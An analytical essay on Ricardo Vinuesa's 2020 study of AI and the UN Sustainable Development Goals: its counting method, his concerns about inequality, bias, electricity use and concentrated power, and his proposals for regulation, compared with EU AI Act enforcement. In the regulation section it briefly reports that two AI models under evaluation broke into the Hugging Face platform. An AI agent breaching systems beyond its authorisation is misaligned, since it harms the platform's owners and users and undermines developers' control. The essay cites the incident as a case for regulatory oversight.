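# Ricardo Vinuesa's case for regulating AI so that it serves sustainable development

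## The 2020 study and the argument drawn from it

Ricardo Vinuesa is a Spanish engineer who uses large computer simulations and machine learning to study turbulence, the irregular motion of air and water around objects such as wings and buildings. He took his doctorate in Chicago in 2013 and worked at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm from 2014 to 2025 before moving to the University of Michigan, according to his research group's page about him (VinuesaLab, *Ricardo Vinuesa*). Outside fluid mechanics, people mostly know him for a study of AI and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) that he led with Francesco Fuso Nerini, an energy researcher at KTH. *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, 2020), published in the journal *Nature Communications*, surveys evidence and argues for regulating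 AI.

UN member states adopted the goals in 2015, with a deadline of 2030. The 17 goals cover subjects such as poverty, hunger, health, education, gender equality, climate and peace, and are divided into 169 targets. Target 1.1 is to end extreme poverty, target 14.1 is to prevent and reduce marine pollution, and target 15.3 is to combat desertification and restore degraded land. Many others concern finance, institutions or data. Governments negotiated the list, and Vinuesa and colleagues call it a political compromise that may miss some of the ways targets affect one another. KTH reported that Vinuesa later joined Fuso Nerini and other academics in calling for the goals to be extended and individual targets reworked.

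### How the authors counted

For each of the 169 targets, Vinuesa and his colleagues looked for published evidence of AI acting as an enabler, which helps the world reach the target, or as an inhibitor, which gets in the way. They defined AI broadly, as any software with at least one of six capabilities: perception, decision-making, prediction, extracting knowledge or patterns from data, interactive communication, and logical reasoning. This definition includes both weather forecasting systems and chatbots.

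They used a consensus-based form of expert elicitation, in which people with relevant knowledge judge a question by a set procedure. The experts were the ten authors themselves, whose fields included engineering, the natural sciences and the social sciences. For each goal, one or more of them searched the literature, and in some cases others completed the analysis. Another author, who had not taken part in that first round, then reviewed the links and the reasoning behind them. The contributors and the reviewer went back and forth until they were satisfied.

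Vinuesa and his co-authors accepted four kinds of evidence: published work on real-world applications, published work from controlled settings such as laboratories, reports from accredited bodies such as the UN, and documented commercial applications. They excluded educated guesses, media reports, public beliefs and real-world applications without peer-reviewed research behind them. One published study was enough to establish a link, though they cite several for nearly all targets.

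Under these rules, AI could enable 134 targets (79%) and inhibit 59 (35%), and both kinds of link appear in all 17 goals. There are 169 targets in total, so at least 24 must be on both lists. Target 1.1 is one of them. Researchers can use AI to find areas of poverty in satellite images, which may prompt international action, but AI may also raise the qualifications that jobs require and so deepen the inequality that keeps people poor.

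The authors also sorted the goals into three groups. In the table, the number of inhibited environmental targets is calculated by subtraction from the total, and the weighted columns apply the reductions the authors report for each group.

| Group | Goals | Targets | Could enable | Could inhibit | Enabled, weighted | Inhibited, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 1–7, 11, 16 | 82 | 67 (82%) | 31 (38%) | 77% | 25% |
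| Economy | 8, 9, 10, 12, 17 | 60 | 42 (70%) | 20 (33%) | 55% | 23% |
| Environment | 13, 14, 15 | 27 | 25 (93%) | 8 (30%) | 85% | 12% |
| All | 1–17 | 169 | 134 (79%) | 59 (35%) | 71% | 23% |

The totals changed slightly before publication. In the 2019 preprint, *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues used a textbook definition of AI and counted 128 enabled targets and 58 inhibited ones. They also reported as a finding that better information about ecosystems may drive people to over-exploit them. In the final version, they presented this as a conjecture without sufficient documentation. Changes of this size do not threaten the overall picture, but they show that the counts depend on judgement.

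### What the weights do

A link that rests on one speculative article is worth less than a link that rests on good data, and the authors tried to allow for this. They sorted their references into four classes and gave each a weight:

- A (weight 1): studies that apply sophisticated tools and data to the particular issue, with results that could generalise;
- B (0.75): studies with data on the issue but limited scope for generalising;
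- C (0.5): anecdotal, qualitative studies;
- D (0.25): purely theoretical or speculative work.

For each target, they then took the highest weight on the positive side and the highest on the negative side. They did not add the weights, because their search was not exhaustive and a target with many papers would have scored higher for that reason alone. In their example, a target has one class B reference for a positive link and two references, classes A and D, for a negative one. The positive score is 0.75. The negative score is 1, from the class A study, and the speculative class D paper does not affect it.

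Weighting in this way lowers the enabled share from 79% to 71% and the inhibited share from 35% to 23%. No target drops out, since even the weakest evidence scores 0.25, so the gap between the plain and weighted shares reflects how good the best evidence is. Dividing the weighted share by the plain one gives an average score of about 0.9 for each enabled target, between classes A and B, and about 0.66 for each inhibited target, between B and C. For harm to the environment the average is roughly 0.4, and Vinuesa and his co-authors report that they found no strong evidence of such harm for any target in that group. The economy is the only group where the positive share falls further than the negative one (15 percentage points against 10), which they link to the large literature on job losses and the thinner one on AI's long-term economic benefits.

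The evidence of harm may be weaker because there is less harm or because fewer people have measured it. The authors lean towards the second explanation, because AI research typically uses quantitative methods, which they think may bias the results towards positive effects. If they are right, the weights add to this bias, because quantitative studies receive a high weight. The rules are also hard to reconcile. They excluded educated conjecture but accepted published speculation as class D evidence, which counts as much as any other evidence in the headline figures of 134 and 59.

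### The limits of a tally

A link means that someone has published evidence that AI could affect a target, regardless of how large or likely the effect would be. A slightly faster way of spotting oil slicks adds one to the total of targets AI could help, and a hiring system that shut women out of a whole industry would add one to the total it could inhibit. The ratio of 134 to 59 therefore doesn't show whether AI does more good than harm. KTH's press office misinterpreted these figures on the day of publication. Its release on the study, *How AI will affect UN goals for climate, development and global stability* (2020), described the result as "a positive impact of 79 percent" and the 59 inhibited targets as ones that would not benefit, although at least 24 of them are also among the 134 that could.

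Counting by target also gives some goals more weight than others. The climate goal has five targets and the goal on global partnerships has 19, so partnerships have nearly four times the weight in the total, for reasons unrelated to their importance. Counting targets separately also hides the connections between them. Suppose AI speeds up economic growth, which then reduces poverty and hunger. The tally can include several benefits from one cause, and if the same growth widens inequality, the resulting harm may spread through the same connections without being recorded. Vinuesa and several of his co-authors touched on this problem in a follow-up, *Assessing whether artificial intelligence is an enabler or an inhibitor of sustainability* (Gupta, Langhans and colleagues, 2021). They summarised a panel discussion that went down to the level of indicators, the statistics that track each target.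 They concluded that people must stop developing AI sector by sector to understand its effects across society, the economy and the environment, which calls for a different kind of analysis more than it repairs the original one.

Benefits are also easier to demonstrate than harms. A laboratory prototype can count as evidence of a benefit, but harms such as political polarisation or a widening gap between countries appear only after many people have used a system for years. Vinuesa and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that a significant fraction of the positive studies used controlled settings, limited datasets or prototypes, which makes real-world effects hard to infer. They expect self-interest to push researchers and industry towards publishing positive results, and they note that detecting harm may take longer studies, for which few established methods exist. They see the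 bias most clearly in the environmental goals. For target 14.5, on conserving coastal and marine areas, an algorithm can pick the mathematically best set of areas to protect, but nobody has worked out how its choices would affect fairness in the long run.

The literature is also geographically narrow. The search found only a handful of cases of AI applied to the goals in countries without strong AI research. In a companion post on Springer Nature Communities, *Using the Sustainable Development Goals to understand and guide AI*, the authors say they learned how little is yet known about the topic. The panel of experts was geographically narrow too, since every institution on the author list is in Sweden, Germany, Spain, New Zealand or the United States. The authors concede that the analysis represents their own perspective and that they may have missed relevant work. They respond to the charge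 of subjectivity by noting that several of them assessed and reviewed each goal, which protects against one person's carelessness but much less against an outlook that all ten share.

The survey is still useful for showing where published evidence existed around 2019 and where it did not, and nobody had previously tried to cover all 169 targets. Even in the later literature, researchers write largely about AI's promise. In *Artificial intelligence in sustainable development research*, Gohr, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) still describe AI as holding "significant potential" to advance the goals.

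### From the counts to regulation

The authors do not set out their case for regulation in steps, but it comes to something like this:

1. AI could affect most of the targets, some for better, some for worse and some in both ways.
2. Left alone, AI development follows profit and existing advantage.
3. Individuals and governments cannot keep up with the pace of change.
4. Sound policy can redirect AI towards the goals.
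5. Therefore governments should regulate AI.

The counts bear only on the opening claim, so the rest of the argument needs other support. Someone who trusts markets could accept every link in the survey and take 134 against 59 as a reason to leave AI unregulated. The totals would be the same even if companies and existing courts dealt with the harms on their own, or if every attempt at regulation backfired.

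Vinuesa and colleagues reason that the projects likely to make the most money will get the funding, and that uses of AI which serve the goals but promise little return may lose out. This is a plausible expectation more than a finding. Their point about existing advantage is better supported, because their own search showed research clustering around the concerns of the countries where AI researchers live. Much of the AI for automating harvests, for example, is in wealthy nations. It is less clear that regulation is the remedy. A law against harmful uses does not fund useful ones that nobody finds profitable, and at this point in the paper Vinuesa and colleagues urge researchers and funders to work on local problems in poorer regions.

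A diagram accompanies the claim about pace. It shows technology, individuals, governments and the environment joined by arrows, with thicker arrows for faster change. The evidence given for the claim is that appropriate legislation is missing. But it may be missing because legislators don't understand the technology, because they understand it but disagree about what to do, or because companies have persuaded them not to act. The diagram itself includes lobbying by technology developers. The reason matters in practice because better-informed legislators would solve only the first problem.

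Vinuesa and his co-authors claim that policy can redirect AI, but they give no example of a law that had done so, and few such laws existed in early 2020. They also argue that regulatory insight, meaning policymakers' understanding of AI, has to come before regulatory oversight, because policy made without understanding is "likely to be ineffective at best and counterproductive at worst". They add that little is known about how AI affects the institutions that would have to regulate it, and that it is hard to enforce rules on systems whose workings nobody can follow. Requiring insight first is sensible, but it makes their case harder to defend. If governments cannot keep pace with AI, it is not obvious how they will understand it in time to regulate it well. They would have to learn about AI faster than the study's own account of the pace of change suggests they can.

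Vinuesa and his co-authors also write that one can imagine AI applications that improve results on the SDGs without fully complying with guidelines on AI ethics. Their call for laws on transparency and accountability therefore has a separate basis in fairness and rights, and would stand even if AI greatly helped achieve all 169 targets.

### Vinuesa's own voice

Vinuesa wrote the paper with nine others, so attributing particular parts of the argument to him takes some care. In KTH's press release, he says that the analysis provides a basis for a "needed dialogue on what kind of future humanity should aim for" and that cities could become safer and more inclusive, but he does not call for regulation. The paper's passage on insight before oversight also appears in the release, almost word for word, as a quotation from Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist whose Future of Life Institute published the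 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Vinuesa presumably agrees with the passage, since he put his name to the paper, but it would be a stretch to credit the idea to him alone.

Vinuesa put little more emphasis on regulation in his early interviews. When he became vice director of KTH's Digitalization Platform in 2020, he talked to KTH about multidisciplinary research. In a German-language interview with the Austrian business outlet Brutkasten, *Wie AI zum Erreichen der Sustainable Development Goals beitragen kann* (2021), he focused on unequal access. He said that economies increasingly depend on AI, while access to the technology and the knowledge needed to train models remain unevenly spread, and that the digital divide had worsened in some regions over the previous ten years. He did see one improvement, that universities can now use computing power remotely instead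 of needing their own supercomputers. He proposed an open international debate about data. He mentioned rules only as an obstacle, saying that national regulations had made collaboration across borders difficult or impossible during the coronavirus crisis. This is consistent with the paper's call for shared principles and legislation among nations, but it suggests that he was worried about badly coordinated rules as well as missing ones.

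Vinuesa most plainly adopts the regulatory argument as his own in his talks. He and Fuso Nerini presented the study in November 2021, and the Digital Futures announcement, *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the SDGs* (2021), used the paper's abstract. In February 2025 he gave a talk in Alicante as the only speaker. ELLIS Alicante's announcement, *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (2025), used the same abstract, including the statement that AI needs "regulatory insight and oversight" if it is to enable sustainable development. It also repeated the figures of 134 and 59, although they come from a literature search that predates ChatGPT by about three years.

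## How AI could work against the goals: inequality, bias, energy and concentrated power

Examples of how AI could inhibit 59 of the targets range from farm machinery to social media, but Vinuesa repeatedly raises four worries: AI may widen inequality, reproduce prejudice, use too much electricity and put too much power into too few hands. Some of these worries have held up much better than others.

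### Inequality

Inequality here covers gaps in income and opportunity, both between countries and within them. Vinuesa and colleagues expect countries without enough data, computing power and trained people to fall further behind as markets come to depend on data analysis. In farming, one of their examples, large producers in rich countries can buy AI-guided equipment that smallholders often can't afford, so the gap between them grows.

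Within countries, Vinuesa and his co-authors argue, automation replaces old jobs with ones that need more skill, which favours the educated, and it moves income from companies' workers to their owners. For the point about skills, they rely on the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who reported that since the mid-1970s US pay had risen by about 25% for people with graduate degrees and fallen by 30% for the average high-school dropout. Most of that period came before companies made much use of machine learning, so the figures reflect the effects of technology in general and of whatever else changed American wages in those decades.

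Vinuesa later returned to the theme with Hoe-Han Goh, a biologist at Universiti Kebangsaan Malaysia. In *Regulating artificial-intelligence applications to achieve the sustainable development goals*, Goh and Vinuesa (2021) point out that not every country can afford a safety net for people who lose out to AI. People who lose income may fall into poverty in a poor country, while a rich one could support them with benefits. If research money goes mainly to profitable projects, as Vinuesa et al. (2020) expect, few people will pay for tools that help the poor.

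In *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people*, Palliyil, Cai and colleagues (2026) reviewed 131 papers, found by searching two databases in March 2024, on AI that individuals can choose to use, such as voice assistants, learning tools and health apps. They extracted 342 use cases and linked them to the goals. Industry, innovation and infrastructure (goal 9) accounted for 44.4% of the use cases and health for 27.2%. Reduced inequalities (goal 10) accounted for 1.2%, or about four use cases, and poverty for none. These figures do not measure inequality directly.

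That pattern is only weak evidence that AI follows profit, though it is roughly what one would expect if it did. Palliyil and colleagues left out anything that only a city, government or company deploys, and most AI for reducing poverty would fall into that group. The satellite maps of poor areas in the 2020 study, for example, would not qualify, because nobody installs one for personal use. The coding also favoured Goal 9, since the reviewers assigned it whenever a paper stressed innovation, often alongside another goal. One researcher screened and coded the papers before the team discussed the results, and the review has no data on funding.

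They also scored each use case from −3 to +3 for its effect on a goal. The average was 1.02, a slight benefit, but they had no information on impact for 221 of the 342 use cases. Where a paper described both good and bad effects on the same goal, they counted the good ones if careful design could clearly deal with the bad. Counting the harms as described would have lowered the average.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The global diffusion of artificial intelligence exposes an efficiency–transformation gap*, compared whole countries. They gave each of 69 countries a yearly AI score from 2000 to 2023, built from AI patents, industrial robots, AI publications, secure internet servers, research staff and digital readiness. They then looked at whether countries with more AI did better on seven of the goals. Rich countries tend to have both more AI and better schools, so a simple correlation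 would prove little. To get around this they used a method called double machine learning. One model predicts a country's score on a goal from eight background conditions, such as income, population and government efficiency, and another predicts its AI score from the same conditions. The method then compares what the two models failed to predict:

β = E[(Y − g(X))(T − m(X))] / E[(T − m(X))²]

Y is the score on the goal, T the AI score, X the background conditions, g(X) and m(X) the two predictions, and E an average. A positive β means that countries with more AI than expected from their background conditions also tend to do better on the goal than expected.

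The estimate stayed positive for education, clean energy and industry whichever type of model made the predictions. For health and cities it depended on the model, and Wu and colleagues found no reliable effect for responsible consumption and climate. The industry result may partly reflect overlapping measures, because the UN tracks goal 9 partly by the number of researchers per million people and the AI score also includes research staff.

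On education, the result runs against Vinuesa's argument. The estimated effect was larger in developing countries (2.2) than in developed ones (1.7), and much larger in countries with low human development (11.6) than in the rest (1.3). If that is right, AI could narrow some gaps. But the low-development group consists of only India, Morocco and Pakistan. The effect stayed positive when each was left out in turn, which gives much more confidence in its direction than in its size. For clean energy, developed countries gained and developing countries as a whole showed no significant effect, though the same three countries did. The sample excluded countries with poor statistics, probably including many of the poorest.

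Wu and colleagues did not measure progress on the poverty and inequality goals, and a country's education score can rise while its poorest children fall behind. Their data end in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. They project that regional gaps will last through the century even in their most favourable scenario, but 24 years of data are a weak basis for a forecast to 2100. It is still unclear whether AI is widening the gap between countries, and neither study tests whether it moves income from workers to owners.

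### Bias

A biased system treats some groups systematically worse than others. Vinuesa and colleagues trace the problem mainly to data. Their clearest example is word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. If news articles tend to mention women near words for housework and men near words for engineering, the numbers carry the same association, and so may any program built on them. A system that learns from recruiters' past choices may likewise show job adverts to the kinds of people recruiters used to favour. Vinuesa and colleagues also worry that predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it, could lead to unequal access to justice, particularly for minorities. Arrest records partly reflect where the police chose to look, so software that learns from them may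 send the police back to the same places.

The authors also see a possible benefit. Because a model learns from past decisions, it can act as a "mirror" that helps an institution see and correct its own unfairness.

More recent evidence suggests that AI can reflect society inaccurately. Douglas Guilbeault, Solène Delecourt and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that online images and videos show women as younger than men across occupations, although US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. Language models reproduced this distortion. When the researchers had ChatGPT write and rate résumés, it presented women as younger and less experienced, and it rated older men more highly. An employer who relied on such a model to understand the workforce would get a false picture of it.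 The evidence is unusually strong because ages can be checked against official figures, whereas most stereotypes are hard to check. The study doesn't measure how many real applicants lose jobs because of this bias.

Vinuesa and colleagues also call the choice of problems "biased" because it favours the countries where AI researchers live. Better data would not correct this second kind of bias. A company could remove every stereotype from its training text and still build harvesting robots only for large farms in rich countries. A fair choice of problems does not guarantee fair data either, since a team working on rural health in Kenya may have to train its model on scans of European patients. Vinuesa and colleagues also criticise the lack of gender, racial and ethnic diversity among AI developers. This probably matters more for the choice of problems than for bias in the data, because a model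 trained on the same news articles will have much the same associations even if a diverse team builds it.

### Electricity

AI runs largely in data centres, which need electricity to power and cool their computers. Vinuesa and colleagues warned that this demand could undermine the goals on energy and climate, especially where the electricity comes from fossil fuels. They cited estimates from a 2018 *Nature* feature that information and communications technology could need up to 20% of the world's electricity by 2030, compared with around 1% when they wrote. They also mentioned Bitcoin, which uses as much electricity as some countries but is not AI under their definition.

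The 20% now looks far too high. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* forecasts that they will use 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of world electricity demand. That is almost the same as the 945 TWh forecast a year earlier in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. In November 2026, Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* reported a slightly higher figure, roughly 1,000 TWh, from the agency's scenario based on stated government policies.

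The two percentages do not measure the same thing, because information technology includes networks, phones and home computers as well as data centres. Still, for the 20% to come true, everything outside the data centres would have to use about 17% of the world's electricity, nearly six times as much as the data centres themselves. The starting figure of 1% is also odd, because data centres alone reached 1.5% in 2025, according to the IEA. The 1% probably covered only data centres. If so, the rise from 1% to 20% compares data centres with all of information technology.

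Energy use per AI task has been falling at least tenfold each year, and a simple text query now typically uses less electricity than running a television for the same length of time. But generating video, or having a model reason at length or work as an agent, can use hundreds or thousands of times more electricity than a simple text query. In 2025, electricity consumption rose by 50% at AI-focused data centres and by 17% at data centres overall. The IEA thinks that shortages of chips, equipment and grid connections will hold back growth for the next few years, but that demand could exceed its forecast after 2030.

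Data centres' share of electricity demand can be small globally but much larger in some places. In the United States, they account for around half of the expected growth in electricity demand to 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Developers there who can't wait for a grid connection are planning their own gas-fired plants. The IEA expects data-centre emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, around 2% of the electricity sector's total. It also estimates that established uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy (about 3,600 TWh) by then, if companies overcome the barriers to using them. The largest barrier in its survey of energy companies is a lack of digital skills.

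In 2020, Vinuesa and his co-authors had no strong evidence that AI harmed the environment, and for worldwide electricity use that admission has held up better than the 20% figure. Wu and colleagues point to a less visible problem, which is that using energy more efficiently did not reliably lead to progress on climate. Countries where AI had spread further used less energy per unit of output, but they also had slightly less green innovation, perhaps because early investment in AI went to whatever was commercially profitable.

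Besides better cooling and renewable power, the 2020 study recommends building existing knowledge into AI models. In physics-informed deep learning, researchers include known physical laws in a model's training so it doesn't have to learn them from enormous amounts of data. This suits fluid mechanics very well. An equivalent is harder to see for models that generate video or write software, and those are the uses the IEA expects to push up demand.

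### Concentrated power

The fourth worry is that a few companies or governments will control technology that everyone else depends on, and so gain influence over markets, opinions and laws. Vinuesa and colleagues first raise this in the 2020 study as a point about income. The combined revenues of General Motors, Ford and Chrysler in 1990 were almost the same as those of Google, Apple and Facebook in 2014, but the Silicon Valley firms had one-ninth as many employees and were worth 30 times more on the stock market. The study uses this comparison to illustrate money moving from workers to investors. It is weak evidence about AI, because carmakers and internet companies differ in many other ways, and Apple pays other firms to assemble its phones. Spending on data centres is a better sign of concentration today. According to the IEA, five technology companies now invest more than the whole world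 invests in producing oil and natural gas.

The same study also warns about "big nudging", which means using large amounts of personal data and AI to exploit people's psychological weaknesses and steer their decisions. A company might do this to sell something, or a political campaign to win votes. Citizen scores go further than nudging, because an authority rates people on their behaviour and uses the rating to control them. The authors' main objection is that citizens don't know which data go into the score or how it may harm them. On whether nudging works, they write that current evidence refutes the idea that fake news simply determines what people think, and that long-term effects are possible but unstudied.

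Goh and Vinuesa were less careful a year later. They say the consultancy Cambridge Analytica manipulated elections through Facebook, and cite a news report, a kind of source that the 2020 study had ruled out as evidence. Cambridge Analytica certainly misused people's data, but that does not show that it changed how they voted. Goh and Vinuesa conclude from the case that policymakers should "think twice about the aggressive lobbying of tech giants against regulations". They treat lobbying, which had been one arrow in a diagram in 2020, as a reason to distrust what companies say about the rules they would have to follow. That reason holds whether or not big nudging works.

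In *Balancing AI and human insights in scientific discovery*, Vinuesa, Pilar Manchón of Google Research and two colleagues (2025) warn that a few companies or countries that control the most advanced AI tools could monopolise scientific discovery and use it to dominate others. They add that laboratories may come to depend on proprietary models, which would make research everywhere more fragile. They also recall how the US sugar industry used manipulated research and lobbying to shift the blame for health problems onto fat, and expect that language models would make such a campaign more efficient.

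### Can language models discover anything new?

In the 2025 paper, Vinuesa and colleagues also write that large language models (LLMs) are designed to fill gaps between known facts, "not to generate truly novel insights". They argue that an AI in the period just after Newton could have refined his mechanics and pushed it to its limits, but without the insight of an Einstein or a Planck, it would never have arrived at relativity or quantum theory.

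They fear this would make research more cautious. An analysis of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents had already found that research has become less disruptive since the 1940s. They attribute this decline partly to incentives that favour safe projects. If scientists write proposals with LLMs and reviewers judge them with LLMs, conventional ideas may always win. In one survey, 19% of researchers said they already used LLMs in peer review.

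Within a year, AI had produced results that are very hard to describe as filling gaps. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, as Live Science reported that month in "Why would you ruin your career?". The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and Vinuesa's simulations of turbulence solve them approximately. About 10,000 AI agents, working for 88 hours, proved that under a smooth outside force the equations can produce infinite speeds. A computer has checked the proof. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The proof implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, which in practice means that no fast method is likely to exist. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, described the result in "The Mathocalypse" (October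 2026). Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, said that the proof's central construction was entirely new.

Unique Games is the stronger counterexample, because people dispute where the idea for the Navier–Stokes proof came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its method after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. A defender of the 2025 paper could reply that people had posed both problems long before, and that Einstein's achievement was to change the questions physicists asked. That distinction is fair, and the proofs don't refute it, but it is a much narrower claim than the paper's, since most of what scientists call a breakthrough answers a question somebody else had already asked.

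The paper's two warnings never fitted together very well. If LLMs could only fill gaps, whoever controlled the best ones would monopolise routine work, which would be profitable but would hardly make them dominant. Now that LLMs can settle problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, it matters a great deal who can afford to run 10,000 agents for four days, and few universities can. The same company produced both proofs. The Navier–Stokes dispute also shows that researchers who depend on a proprietary model may be working with a competitor's tool. Buckmaster had been using OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, and OpenAI has had to argue that those prompts could not have influenced its model.

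OpenAI published both proofs, so other mathematicians can check them and build on them. A company that controls the tools of discovery controls the results only if it keeps them private. But it can still decide which problems its agents work on, and solving a famous prize problem brings more publicity than finding a cheaper way to irrigate a small farm.

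## What he asks of regulation and transparency

Vinuesa sets out his demands for governing AI in short papers that he wrote with different people between 2020 and 2025, rather than in a single programme. They range from educating legislators to replacing parts of a neural network with formulas.

### Insight before oversight

In the 2020 study, Vinuesa and colleagues call insight even more urgent than oversight, because ignorant rules could do harm. Putting insight first could delay rules that people need now. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a panel of 40 independent experts, described in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel wrote in its preliminary report that governments need evidence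 to regulate AI well, but conclusive evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed.

Vinuesa and his co-authors call adequate laws and policies a first step, so they are not telling governments to wait. But the same passage of their study also puts insight first, and the two are hard to reconcile. It might be better to start with rules that require little understanding of AI and produce more of it. For example, legislators don't need to know how a language model works to require its developer to report serious accidents.

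The EU has begun to work this way. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers over AI models on 2 August and sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the European Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

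So governments can learn from oversight, provided they have people to read the answers. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The warning about rules written in ignorance applies much more strongly to laws that dictate how developers build a model, because legislators could easily get those wrong.

### Democratic control

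The 2020 study calls for public oversight but contains relatively little about democratic control. Vinuesa and colleagues warn that in regions without ethical scrutiny, transparency and democratic control, AI might encourage nationalism and hatred of minorities, and bias elections. They want all nations represented in the debate about AI, and they favour informational self-determination, in which people take an active part in how AI systems handle their data. In *The potential of artificial intelligence for achieving healthy and sustainable societies*, a chapter Vinuesa co-wrote, Sirmacek, Gupta and colleagues (2022) add that the law should limit the use of medical records. Their concerns include how much data a company receives and how long it can keep it.

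The texts describe no institution for any of this, and do not say who would convene the debate, who would vote, or what would happen when countries disagreed. Control over one's own data is also an individual right and does little for collective decisions. A patient's right to refuse to share medical records won't stop the local police from buying crime-forecasting software. The warning about undemocratic regions also seems too narrow, because the Cambridge Analytica affair, which Goh and Vinuesa cite, took place in established democracies.

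The UN has since set up something close to the debate the study called for. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) reported that the UN had scheduled its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for July 2026 in Geneva, where governments, technology companies, academics and civil society would meet for two days. The Dialogue gives more countries a voice, but many governments at a UN meeting do not answer to voters. The UN's scientific panel faces a related problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that governments need advice that takes account of politics, while scientists need freedom from political influence for their advice to be credible.

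### Rules for uses and rules for models

Goh and Vinuesa want regulation to focus on concrete applications of AI rather than on the technology in general. They think such rules would be easier to enforce and would leave room for research and development. Both reasons are plausible. A court can decide whether an employer used software to reject candidates unlawfully, but it would struggle to decide what broke a rule about AI as a whole. Researchers could keep working on new methods, since the law would apply only when somebody used them for a regulated purpose.

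In the same paper, they strongly support an 18th Sustainable Development Goal, Digital Technologies Serving People and the Planet, which the Montreal Statement on Sustainability in the Digital Age had proposed in 2019. Such a goal would give digital technology its own place on the UN's agenda, but it would not be enforceable, because the goals do not bind companies and countries face no penalty for missing them. It would also come late, since the existing goals end in 2030.

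Regulating by application is difficult for general-purpose models because they have no single use. The same language model can sort CVs, write a birthday poem and look for security holes in software. A rule about recruitment applies to an employer who uses the model to sort CVs, but the employer can't inspect or correct the developer's training data. The Hugging Face breach is an even harder case because OpenAI was still evaluating the agents responsible, so there was no application, such as a recruitment system or medical device, for a rule to cover.

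In fairness to Goh and Vinuesa, they wrote a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the European Commission's 2021 proposal for what became the AI Act took the same approach, sorting AI systems by the risk of their uses. The EU's member states and Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The law now combines both approaches, and its parts take effect at different times.

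| Part of the AI Act | Examples | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | Eight bans in force since February 2025, a ninth since December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Large language models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| High-risk uses | CV sorting, exam scoring, credit scoring | Rules start in December 2027 |
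| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Robot-assisted surgery | Rules start in August 2028 |

The examples of banned and high-risk uses come from the European Commission's *AI Act*. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

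The table complicates the claim about enforceability. Detailed rules for high-risk uses have been slow to take effect, partly because they depend on technical standards and national authorities. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point. In mid-2026 the EU amended the law to postpone the rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presented the amendment as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that it mostly gained time and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

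Rules on models became enforceable sooner, probably because they cover fewer companies and a single office enforces them. But the signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check. The bans, which are rules about uses, came into force first. Goh and Vinuesa's approach therefore works well where a legislator can simply prohibit something, and less well where a use is legal but needs elaborate safeguards.

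The legal scholar Jon Truby would put more duties on developers than Vinuesa does. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence to benefit the UN Sustainable Development Goals* (2020), he argues for regulating early because unregulated AI will eventually cause some grave harm, and an angry public will then push legislators into badly designed restrictions. Early rules would protect innovation as well as people. They would include continual audits of algorithms and professional certification for programmers. Countries could refuse to import software that did not comply, and a market as large as the EU could influence developers everywhere.

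So far, the predicted crackdown has not come, at least in Europe, where the Commission responded to the 2026 incidents with questions. Truby's most distinctive proposal is a legal requirement that AI benefit the SDGs. This would be hard to apply, because Vinuesa's own survey linked AI to benefits for so many targets that almost any developer could claim to help one. A stricter test might exclude harmless software unrelated to the goals, such as a chess program. Goh and Vinuesa ask for less, but a regulator could more easily judge whether a particular use does harm than whether it benefits the SDGs.

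### Interpretability

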